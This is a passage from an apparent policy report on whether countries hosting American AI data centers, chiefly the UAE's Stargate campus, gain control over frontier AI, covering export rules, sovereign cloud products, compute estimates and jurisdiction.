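By October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was presenting AI services as a possible export for the UAE. He said the country's network connections could let the planned infrastructure reach about four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* points out that nobody has explained the figure, and that G42's announcement of the campus named no overseas customers and gave no revenue forecast. Exporting AI services would make the UAE more like an oil exporter, because it would be selling a product and not just renting out space. To do that, it would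 need a model and the right to sell it.

In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati writer directly links computing to oil. His grandfather dived for pearls, his father worked in oil, and he expects the UAE to live on computing next. He also calls computing the most ambitious bet the country has ever made and "the one most likely to fail".

### The same hold as a danger to Washington

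Many security analysts in Washington accept that hosting gives a state a hold on frontier AI, and they worry that an American lab that builds in Abu Dhabi therefore hands some of that hold to the Emirati government. In the Brookings paper, Rocha, Belle and colleagues warn that host states may gain "structural leverage" over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute. Moving the computing elsewhere would be expensive. They compare the risk, with reservations, to the dependence on Taiwan for chip manufacturing, and suggest that the United States could end up with new commitments to defend the places where its labs train their models.

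The objection is stronger when the host is an autocracy with ties to China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to host more data centers, advise the United States not to rely too heavily on the Gulf. They cite the Gulf governments' close ties to China, those governments' interest in using AI for surveillance, and the region's instability. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain.

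The Iranian strikes are a separate problem from Emirati leverage, but they reduce that leverage in one respect. A lab that fears losing a site to drones has a reason to keep a copy of its work and some spare capacity elsewhere, which also protects it against pressure from the host. In the Carnegie model, a long war would move the UAE from first to sixth of ten countries ranked as places to build data centers.

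In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) tried to define how many chips would be too many. It estimated that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on course for frontier-scale data centers. More than a million by 2027, if they all went to one company, could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

G42's first license, for 35,000 chips, comes to about 90,000 H100-equivalents if each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s. Its full share under the 2025 agreement would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents over two years, which is above the lower threshold. But the thresholds have become outdated as chips have improved. By March 2026 the largest cluster that Epoch AI tracked was about 1 GW, or some 1.25 million H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of chips to power. The objection therefore depends on G42's share of frontier computing when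 the chips arrive.

American policy has moved toward the deals anyway. Biden administration officials rejected a 5 GW cluster in the UAE because they thought it would send jobs abroad and outsource vital national security infrastructure, according to Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?*. Trump's advisers feared that further refusals would push the UAE toward chips from China's Huawei, although Huawei had not yet exported any AI chips. When Washington loosened its export rules again in 2026, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* predicted that the change would increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy and give China easier access to American chips through Middle Eastern data centers.

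Janet Egan, a former Australian official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a position between the two camps. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argues for keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, while supplying other partners with computing below that level. She would continue the Gulf partnerships, with safeguards to stop those countries from overtaking the United States in computing. She would trust Australia and Britain with frontier work, so the most important sites would go to the states with the least reason to threaten Washington.

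Defenders of the deals reply that the United States can manage the risks. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* calls the concerns real but finds "none that the US can't address", and argues that Gulf money and electricity will give American labs more computing than they would otherwise have. CSET is more cautious and thinks the partnerships could become prototypes for later American deals if both sides carry them out well. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, by contrast, finds no evident reason why the UAE and Saudi Arabia would refrain from using the sites as leverage.

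OpenAI's reply to the security objection is in tension with its offer to governments. In its statement on security, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its models or systems without its direct approval, and that it will assess the risks before deploying a new model at any site. It also lists keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America among its guiding principles. If OpenAI keeps these promises, the host gets local service and some protection for its data, but little hold on frontier AI. Stronger safeguards would reduce both the security risk to the United States and what the United Arab Emirates gains from hosting.

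### What would have to be true

Writing for Carnegie, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that hosting makes influence "far more likely". They concede that a data center built by Microsoft in Kenya, or by OpenAI's cloud partners in Britain, is still largely a foreign operation, and that the host does not automatically control the models running there. A model running locally also falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it, so a working copy seized by the host would lose value.

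Whether it does so at leased sites depends on facts that their argument mostly takes for granted:

- Do frontier labs train new models at these sites, or do they only run finished ones there?
- If the host's law and American law conflict, which of them do the operator and the lab obey?
- Could the host shut the site or keep the machines at a price it would be willing to pay, and would the lab lose more than time and money?
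- When the lease ends or the tenant leaves, does the host have chips, engineers and a model that it can use without the lab's help?

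## The case that control stays with the labs and Washington

A frontier lab that trains in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas still chooses what to train and keeps the weights. The chips still come from an American vendor, usually Nvidia, which also writes and updates much of the software that runs them. The US government still controls chip exports and, as it showed in June 2026, can restrict access to the model too. Training abroad changes the landlord and the electricity supplier. People who doubt the Carnegie argument say it changes nothing else that matters for frontier training, so the host has gained an industrial site but very little control over AI.

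### The model, the chips and the permission

OpenAI has said that its program for countries does not aim to help governments own models, according to Stanford HAI. Partner countries can adapt OpenAI's models to their languages and public services, but they cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. Without that access, a host country has little chance of influencing OpenAI's next model.

The best evidence of Washington's power is an order it gave to a different lab. In June 2026 the government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its top models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*,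 2026). Until then, a ministry that relied on either model would have lost access to it, even if the servers were nearby. The order shows that a lab will cut off its foreign customers when its own government insists, but it doesn't prove that Washington could halt a training run abroad, because it concerned only the use of finished models.

Washington's chip rules also depend on which company uses a data center. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients and users with American headquarters can qualify for an exclusion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data center in Malaysia can therefore get these chips more easily if its tenant is headquartered in the United States.

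Bresnick (2026), however, points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Washington can decide who gets the hardware, but the customer, which at a leased site is the lab, then has a good deal of freedom in using it. This supports the claim that control stays with the lab, but weakens the claim that Washington controls whatever U.S. chips make possible.

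### What "sovereign" products change

Governments worried about this dependence can buy products that promise to reduce it. Stanford HAI surveyed these products using public announcements up to June 2026, counting only projects under labels such as Nvidia's "AI factory", a data center that Nvidia designs as a complete package. The researchers found AI factories in 25 countries. They also found 18 partnerships under OpenAI for Countries, about half of which involve Stargate.

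For cloud services, they judged control mainly by who runs the machines and who has administrative access. The offerings fell into three groups.

| Type of cloud | Who runs it | Example | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's cloud with added controls | The hyperscaler | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, where customers can hold their own encryption keys | Ownership, operation and exposure to American law |
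| Partner-run cloud | A local company | Bleu, a French joint venture that uses Microsoft's technology | The underlying technology |
| Disconnected cloud | Local staff with security clearance | Google Distributed Cloud | The technology, and possibly some exposure to a remote shutdown |

The partner-run cloud illustrates Stanford HAI's main finding, that dependence more often changes form than ends. A French agency that moves from Microsoft's own cloud to Bleu no longer relies on Microsoft's staff, but it still relies on Microsoft's software. The smaller firms in the survey also rely on foreign technology. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, offers Australians local data centers and models that run on Nvidia chips. The products do have benefits, such as keeping government records in the country and giving some local developers their first access to AI chips.

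The finding is a judgment based on published descriptions. Nobody measured a country's dependence before and after a purchase, or tested whether a partner-run cloud would survive if its American supplier withdrew. Stanford HAI takes money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and one of the survey's four authors consults for Google. Bias toward the funders would presumably have made the verdict on their products kinder, so the main finding is credible. The resulting advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers is more favorable to the funders.

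In one way, leased sites are worse for the host than anything in the table. A sovereign cloud protects a customer from its provider, which gives a French agency, for example, more control over its records. At a leased site the customer is the foreign lab, so the same technology would give an American lab more control over its model. If OpenAI holds the encryption keys in Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Emirati government cannot read the data.

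### Why no country owns every layer

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, go further and argue that full sovereignty over AI is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". Their report, from Brookings and a Brussels think tank, divides AI into layers, from minerals and electricity through chips and data centers to models and applications. A few countries or companies dominate each critical layer. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the finest circuits. China comes closest to having every layer, and even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories and on minerals that China processes.

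They recommend "managed interdependence", which means choosing dependencies deliberately. A government would list what it relies on at each layer and work on the weaknesses it can fix within about three to five years. It would also buy from several suppliers and insist on technical standards that make switching possible. They think most countries have the best chance of real control in applications, where local law, language and needs matter most.

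Tanner and colleagues cite the UAE as one example of a mixed arrangement. Under a 2024 partnership, G42 kept ownership of the physical infrastructure while Microsoft took over operations and compliance. The UAE got advanced computing on its own soil but gave an American company control of many decisions about security and governance. Tanner and colleagues see a similar pattern in Stargate UAE and call the country an infrastructure hub rather than a producer of AI in its own right.

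Full sovereignty is impossible, but that alone doesn't show that a host lacks power over a lab. The Netherlands is far from self-sufficient in AI, yet ASML gives it leverage over the whole industry. A host could likewise depend on foreigners for almost everything and still have power over a lab if it supplied something the lab couldn't get elsewhere.

A useful test of control, from Tanner and colleagues, is whether a layer has real alternatives. Chip factories have no good substitute for ASML's machines. A lab looking for a powered data hall can choose among the Gulf, the Nordic countries, Portugal and Texas, though electricity shortages shorten the list. The host has far fewer suppliers to choose from for leading chips and almost no alternatives for a leading model. Each side depends on the other, but the lab can replace the host much more easily than the host can replace the lab.

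### Oil concessions and what came after them

Some critics think the language of sovereignty hides this imbalance. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), Yew, Creasey and colleagues argue that technology companies have turned a political value into a product. Once a government can buy a "sovereign" data center or language model, the seller gets to define what sovereignty means. The government also benefits, because it can point to the purchase as proof of national ambition, so neither side has much reason to ask who would be in charge afterward.

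Yew and colleagues draw a comparison with the oil concessions of the early and middle 20th century, under which Middle Eastern governments gave foreign companies exclusive rights to land in return for royalties. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and hired historians and political scientists to tell the story of how it helped modernize the country. They find the same tone in the posts tagged "sovereign" on Nvidia's corporate blog from 2019 to 2025.

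When Iranians objected to their share of the profits, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, responded with new formulas for calculating royalties. The formulas turned a dispute about who should control the oil into a negotiation about how much Iran should receive. A data center's host country could similarly bargain hard over jobs, taxes and reserved computing capacity without ever raising the question of what the lab trains.

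One objection is that the oil concessions ended. Saudi Arabia acquired a quarter of Aramco in 1973, raised its stake to 60 percent in 1974 and owned the whole company by 1980. If countries that host data centers can do the same, the labs' control may be temporary.

Yew and colleagues reply that oil states still depended on foreign expertise after they nationalized. The companies had trained local people to operate equipment, but most of the engineering and research stayed abroad. They are right about this, but they understate what the Saudi government gained, which was the power to set production levels and keep the revenue.

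A better reason to doubt the parallel is that oil stays in the ground during a dispute, while a government that seized a data center would be left with aging chips, and perhaps without the model. When Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, it lacked tankers and customers. A British-led boycott cut off most of its exports while companies pumped more elsewhere, and after the coup of 1953 a consortium of foreign companies took over the running of the industry. Iran still had its oil when conditions improved.

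Yew and colleagues acknowledge a related limit to their analogy. Oil companies came to a country for a resource that was already there, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. Land and electricity are valuable, but many countries have some to offer.

The Saudi method of buying in gradually applies better here than seizure does. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped found, already invests in AI infrastructure and chips around the world. A large voting stake in a lab could give Abu Dhabi more say over training than hosting any number of data centers would. But a country could buy that influence without hosting any.

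### Critics and exporters agree

Critics in countries that use American technology call these arrangements dependence. Yew and colleagues report that France's digital minister, at a cloud summit in 2025, described American companies' partnerships with European ones as "sovereignty-washing". In November 2025, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was the only place with a de facto preference for foreign suppliers, and called for sovereignty criteria to be used in choosing the EU's large AI data centers. Both were arguing for more European technology.

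American officials cite much the same relationship as a reason to export. When the government approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* promised that the sales would promote "continued American AI dominance". The administration's AI Action Plan, which CSET quotes, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. CSET expects the United States to stay closely tied to its allies through chips, cloud services and models, even as those allies work toward more autonomy. On this reasoning, the owners of foreign data centers full of American equipment will need to buy more of it.

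President Trump created a federal program by executive order in July 2025 to promote such exports, which are sold to allies as packages of infrastructure, software and models. By July 2026 the program had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel of the Commerce Department called the competition with China "a race America has to win". EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) reported that in November the administration was planning to name more than two dozen participating companies, possibly including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, but that federal help would be conditional.

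In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to treat the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. They are also two of the three Carnegie writers who argue that hosting brings influence. The two positions are compatible if a site gives some influence to both the host government and Washington.

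The agreement between critics and officials is weaker evidence than it looks. A European minister who wants money for local companies has a reason to stress dependence, and an American official who must defend chip sales to the Gulf has a reason to stress American control. Security analysts in Washington disagree with both. They fear that host countries will gain leverage, which they would have little reason to fear if American control were as complete as the Commerce Department suggests.

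Washington also weakens its position when it uses its power, because it risks scaring off foreign customers, much as a host that shuts down a site scares off its next tenant. After the order against Anthropic, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that its decision-makers no longer valued the strategy behind the export program. An unnamed industry source warned that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI. Both spoke to Axios, and 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026) summarized the Axios report in Chinese. Tanner and colleagues had already cautioned that talk of "dominance" was unlikely to reassure allies. They noted that Chinese models had been downloaded 818 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and American ones 601 million times.

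### A matter of degree

Supporters of hosting can accept nearly all of this and still object that the standard is too high, because they claim hosts gain something closer to CSET's partial sovereignty than to full control. A state with a large data center can inspect it, tax it and cut its power. If a lab or Washington withdrew a model, the chips would still be in the country, and someone could run an openly available model on them. That fallback would be very valuable in a crisis, provided the host could get access to the machines.

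This is a good reply to the claim that hosts gain nothing. It is less convincing about frontier training, because being able to stop a lab's work doesn't bring a state much closer to directing that work or doing its own. Comparing the leased site with "no site at all" also favors leasing. A government could use the same electricity for a smaller cluster that it owned and ran itself, and would then decide what every chip did. For a state that wants control, the leased site has to be better than that alternative too.

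Several kinds of evidence would refute the view that control stays with the labs and Washington. The clearest would be a lab changing how it trained or tested a model because a host demanded it, when the lab could have moved the work elsewhere. A lab could also come to rely so heavily on one foreign site that losing it would delay its next model by many months. The claim that Washington keeps control would fail if a host broke the terms of its chip licenses and kept receiving chips. A host would also have gained control if it took over the capacity at a leased site and trained its own leading model there.

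## Is frontier training done at leased sites abroad?

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a leading model in Abu Dhabi, Narvik, Sines or the other sites in these deals, and as of December 2026 hardly any of them had enough chips to do so. Abu Dhabi's first buildings were still being commissioned, and Narvik's were still under construction. Sines had chips running, but Epoch AI estimated them at about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, when the largest American site had more than 20 times as many. It is harder to predict whether tenants will train models at the bigger sites once they open, because labs disclose little about where they train and the published deals leave the choice to them.

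### What the labs disclose

SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, has made one of the few clear statements about where a frontier model is trained. In a filing with American regulators before listing its shares, SpaceX wrote that its next model, Grok 5, was "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage on his blog. A company seeking investors has to describe what its assets do, so these filings disclose more than a lab's product launch does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not routinely name the site where they trained a model.

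Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images, building permits and company statements, and names the likely owner and user of each. It lists OpenAI as the user of Abilene, for example, and both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. Satellite images show cooling equipment, from which researchers can estimate how much power the chips draw, but not what work the chips do. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a site can also run many jobs at once or divide its machines among several users.

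The database is also incomplete. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's operating AI computing, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Some of the sites it covers have no known tenant. Epoch AI expected DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, to reach about 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, nearly twice the first phase of Stargate UAE, but its table lists no chip owner or user for the site.

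The unnamed tenant could be almost anywhere, because people who use AI chips "can dial in remotely", as the researcher Lennart Heim observed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. A lab may therefore already be training a large model at a foreign site that nobody has linked to it. There is no evidence that an American frontier lab is doing this, but the public data could easily miss it.

### What the deals say the sites are for

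The British announcement comes closest to describing a site used only for inference. OpenAI wrote that Stargate UK would let its models "run on local computing power in the UK, for the UK". Its list of uses included "research projects", but in context these were British customers' projects, not OpenAI's work on its next model. The planned size also fits an inference site. The first 8,000 chips would have equaled about 20,000 H100s, counting each chip as 2.5 H100s.

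The two governments behind the Abu Dhabi campus also described it mainly as a place to serve users. The U.S. Department of Commerce called it a regional platform from which American hyperscalers could offer "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles of the UAE. Latency is the delay between a request and the reply, so the phrase points to inference rather than training. OpenAI mentioned the same radius in a statement quoted in Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* (2025).

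OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence that frontier training might take place in Abu Dhabi. It describes Stargate as the company's long-term plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which suggests that the sites will do more than answer users, but the phrase covers the whole program, including Texas. The press release also doesn't bind the tenant, and although the lease might, it isn't public.

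Microsoft is the leaseholder at Narvik and Sines, and it could use the chips for its cloud customers, its own models or OpenAI's models. Even a promise from OpenAI to train only in the United States would not rule out frontier training at either site.

### How much computing the labs use, and where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public figures on the labs' computing. The figures cover five American labs in December 2025 and count research, training and inference together.

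| Lab | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure has the most direct evidence because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The researchers converted power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's machines matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. They repeated the calculation many times with different values for uncertain factors, such as rounding and the delay between a chip's sale and its first use.

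Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second method, which starts from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. This method gives an estimate of 1.64 million, close enough to the first estimate to make it believable. Both methods probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by up to a quarter.

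The other labs' figures are less certain. The one for Anthropic rests largely on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the researchers had to judge how much of the parent company's computing goes to the lab rather than to uses like ranking advertisements.

Neither these numbers nor figures on ownership give locations. The ownership figures count an Amazon chip in Bahrain the same way as one in Indiana, but they do show which companies the labs depend on. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

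Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to show where AI computing has ended up. Its October 2026 figures put 72 percent of the computing added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Smuggling makes counts based on customs records less certain. The same collection reports a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia.

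Government-backed projects make up a substantial share of the market outside the United States. What Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" accounted for around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of these projects.

The five labs had no need to train abroad in 2025, because the United States had enough computing for everything they did. Their medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operating total at roughly 16 million at the end of that year. If 72 percent of it was in the United States, the country had about 11.5 million, nearly twice what the labs used for all purposes. Other customers wanted those chips too, so these figures don't show that the labs did all their training there.

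That could change if OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding computing faster than the rest of the industry. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI assumes the two labs start with 20 percent of the world's supply and their share grows by a third each year. They would then use about 80 percent within five years. Long before that, they would have to take good capacity wherever they could find it.

### Abu Dhabi beside the largest American sites

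Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi to hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares that with the five largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's database in late 2026, all in the United States.

| Site | Main users | H100-equivalents | Abu Dhabi's first phase as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 17 percent |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 25 percent |
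| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 31 percent |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 33 percent |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 33 percent |

The order of the largest sites is uncertain. In early November, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's power capacity at 946 MW and ranked it below New Carlisle, but the newer figure is 1,246 MW. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size could change the order of the American sites, but it would not close the gap between Abu Dhabi and Abilene.

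The first phase in Abu Dhabi is about the size Abilene reached in December 2025, so OpenAI's site in the UAE is opening a year behind its site in Texas. In the spring of 2025, the Abu Dhabi phase would have been the largest AI data center Epoch AI tracked. The size of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The first phase equals 15 percent of all the computing OpenAI used at the end of 2025, with an estimated range of 12 to 20 percent. Its share of today's fleet is much smaller. No comparable estimate exists for December 2026, but Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. With better chips, that would be about four times the computing of a year earlier, and the first phase would add less than 4 percent.

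At the full gigawatt, the Abu Dhabi site would have 2.02 million H100-equivalents, 16 percent more computing than everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI projects that it will reach this size at the beginning of 2028, which is probably too early. OpenAI expects to be far larger by then. Its internal forecast for 2027 is a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, Abu Dhabi would supply about a twelfth.

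The Abu Dhabi site's size isn't evidence of a hidden plan to train there, because it's quite possible that ordinary inference for the Gulf, India and East Africa will need a gigawatt by 2028. That is a lot of computing by 2025 standards. OpenAI divided its computing that year roughly evenly between inference and research, so it served around a billion users worldwide with about 870,000 H100-equivalents. The full Abu Dhabi site would have 2.3 times as many. But people use these models more every year, and newer models do more computing for each answer.

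### A training run in Abu Dhabi, worked out

Researchers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second (a 2 followed by 15 zeros) on 8-bit numbers. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and 35 percent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption for a large run. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. For the first phase in Abu Dhabi, this gives:

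253,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations

The largest training run of known size is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. The Abu Dhabi run would be nearly three times as large, and some 65 times the size of GPT-4's, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The estimate can also be checked in chip-hours, without relying on the 35 percent figure. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on known details about its predecessor and assumptions about how far xAI scaled up. The first phase in Abu Dhabi could supply that in 41 days. In 90 days it would supply 546 million H100-hours, or 2.2 times Grok 4's total. At Grok 4's efficiency, that would produce 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations instead of 1.4 × 10²⁷.

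Newer models are harder to compare because the labs don't publish their training compute. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in April 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of around 10²⁷ FLOP. The LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* arrives at a similar figure for Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It assumes a 300 MW cluster running for three months at 40 percent utilization, which yields 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both estimates start from how many chips the labs had, so their agreement is little extra evidence that the figure is right.

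If they are about right, the first phase could train a model on the scale of Mythos in roughly two months. That result depends on some generous assumptions:

- OpenAI would have to give a single run every chip in both buildings, with a fast enough network between them.
- At 25 percent utilization, the 90-day total falls to about 10²⁷.
- If OpenAI trained with 16-bit numbers, which take about twice as long to process, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁶. With low utilization as well, it would drop to about the level of Grok 4.

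Frontier training runs have also grown since April. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Eight months of that growth would take a run of 10²⁷ operations to about 3 × 10²⁷, which the first phase would need more than six months to complete. A lab competing with others is unlikely to wait that long when it has a site four times as large in Texas.

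However, a site that is too small for the year's largest training run can still produce a leading model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had found that refining a smaller model brought better returns.

Abu Dhabi's full one-gigawatt site could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) extrapolated the trend in training runs and found that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The full site would have four-fifths of that. Size alone therefore wouldn't rule out frontier training in Abu Dhabi at either stage, and OpenAI, as the tenant, would choose whether to train there.

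### Why a lab might still train at home

Secrecy is the most obvious reason not to train frontier models at leased sites abroad. But an inference site also holds a complete copy of the model's weights, so a lab that doesn't trust a site with training should hesitate to put its best finished model there. A thief could take more from a training site, which could hold an unreleased model along with the code and experimental results that show how to build the next one. The model at an inference site is already available to customers, and the lab will probably replace it within months.

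Labs do accept some risk of this kind from landlords. Anthropic rents capacity at both Colossus sites from SpaceX, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The terms that Willison quotes cover access and price, not what Anthropic runs there. Still, Anthropic clearly doesn't insist on owning the data centers it uses. A foreign site adds the risk that a government could order access to it. In Abu Dhabi, the person who controls the landlord is also the national security adviser.

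Speed is probably the bigger obstacle for now. The chips in a large run exchange results constantly, so labs prefer to have as many as possible in one place. Epoch AI notes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. OpenAI could not easily add Abu Dhabi's chips to a run in Texas, because the link between the sites would be too slow for most training methods. It would have to do a separate run in Abu Dhabi. To plan that run, OpenAI needs to know when the machines will be ready, and the site had already missed its opening date in the third quarter of 2026.

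A lab that trains abroad is also subject to a second government's laws, and an American export license may restrict what the chips can be used for. The US government could object without writing a new rule. Some security officials support Egan's proposal to keep frontier training in the United States and among its closest allies, and a lab that needs their goodwill to get its next shipment of chips has reason to avoid a dispute with them.

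However, OpenAI is short of computing power. It planned to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, three times as much as the year before. It therefore won't leave a quarter of a million H100-equivalents idle while its users in the Gulf and India are asleep. It will most likely keep its biggest training runs in the United States and use the foreign site for other waiting work, much of which would be research.

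### When inference is part of the training

Final training runs are only one part of making a new model, and often not the largest. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments instead of final runs, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. In a podcast interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explained that a lab wants to be sure its method works before committing to a long and costly run. Most experiments are much smaller than the final run and would fit easily at Narvik or Sines, so a lab could do a good deal of frontier research there without ever training a finished model.

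The later stages of training are even harder to separate from inference, because they consist partly of running the model. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt problems in mathematics or programming. A grading program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights so that successful approaches become more likely. The lab then sends the new weights to all the copies, and the cycle repeats.

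The first step is technically inference. The machines that do it need to receive updated weights periodically and send back text, which takes far less network capacity than the constant exchange of data inside a large training cluster. They can therefore be far from the chips that update the model.

This kind of work used to be a small part of the computing used in training. Until recently, labs used about 100 times as much computing on the first long run as on everything after it, according to Epoch AI. New methods for training "reasoning" models changed that from late 2024, and by one estimate, computing for the later stages grew tenfold every four months. Epoch AI thought that pace could not last much more than a year. But even a few tenfold increases would make the later stages a large share of the total, and more of the computing behind a new model would then look like ordinary use of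 the old one.

A lab can also train a model on another model's outputs. If a large model in Abu Dhabi generated worked solutions to train OpenAI's next system, the chips there would run only inference, but their output would be used in frontier training. Epoch AI asks a related question about whether a smaller model's training total should include the computing that went into a larger model that wrote its training material. There is no agreed answer, so a legal limit on training computing could be hard to apply.

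Whether a lab can switch a site from serving customers to research depends on who runs the machines. Epoch AI notes that a lab may earn money from the chips on which cloud companies sell its models, but may have no power to reassign them to its own research. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI is one of the operators, so it could probably make the switch within hours. At Narvik, OpenAI can use the machines for research if it rents them from Microsoft, but not if Microsoft only runs OpenAI's models there for Microsoft's own customers.

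A host government would find it difficult to enforce a rule that allowed inference but banned training. An inspector could see that the chips were running a model and perhaps that they were generating text. To find out whether that text went to customers or was used to train a new model, the inspector would need records of where it was sent. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI and Oracle hold those records.

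## Whose law reaches the machines

The operators' records are in Abu Dhabi, but American companies hold them, so a court in either country could demand them. If one government ordered OpenAI or Oracle to hand something over and the other forbade it, the company would have to disobey one of them.

### Territory and nationality

International law recognizes claims of authority based on both territory and nationality. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over what happens within its borders and over conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects inside them. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its citizens and companies wherever they act. A company's nationality can therefore give a state a "jurisdictional hook", Richardson and colleagues' term for a legal basis for claiming authority over something abroad, such as a data center.

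The claims overlap at every leased site. The table shows who has which at four of them.

| Site | By territory | Through the operator | Through the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | UAE | United States (OpenAI and Oracle) | United States (OpenAI) |
| Narvik | Norway | Britain (Nscale) | United States (Microsoft) |
| Sines | Portugal | Britain (Nscale) | United States (Microsoft) |
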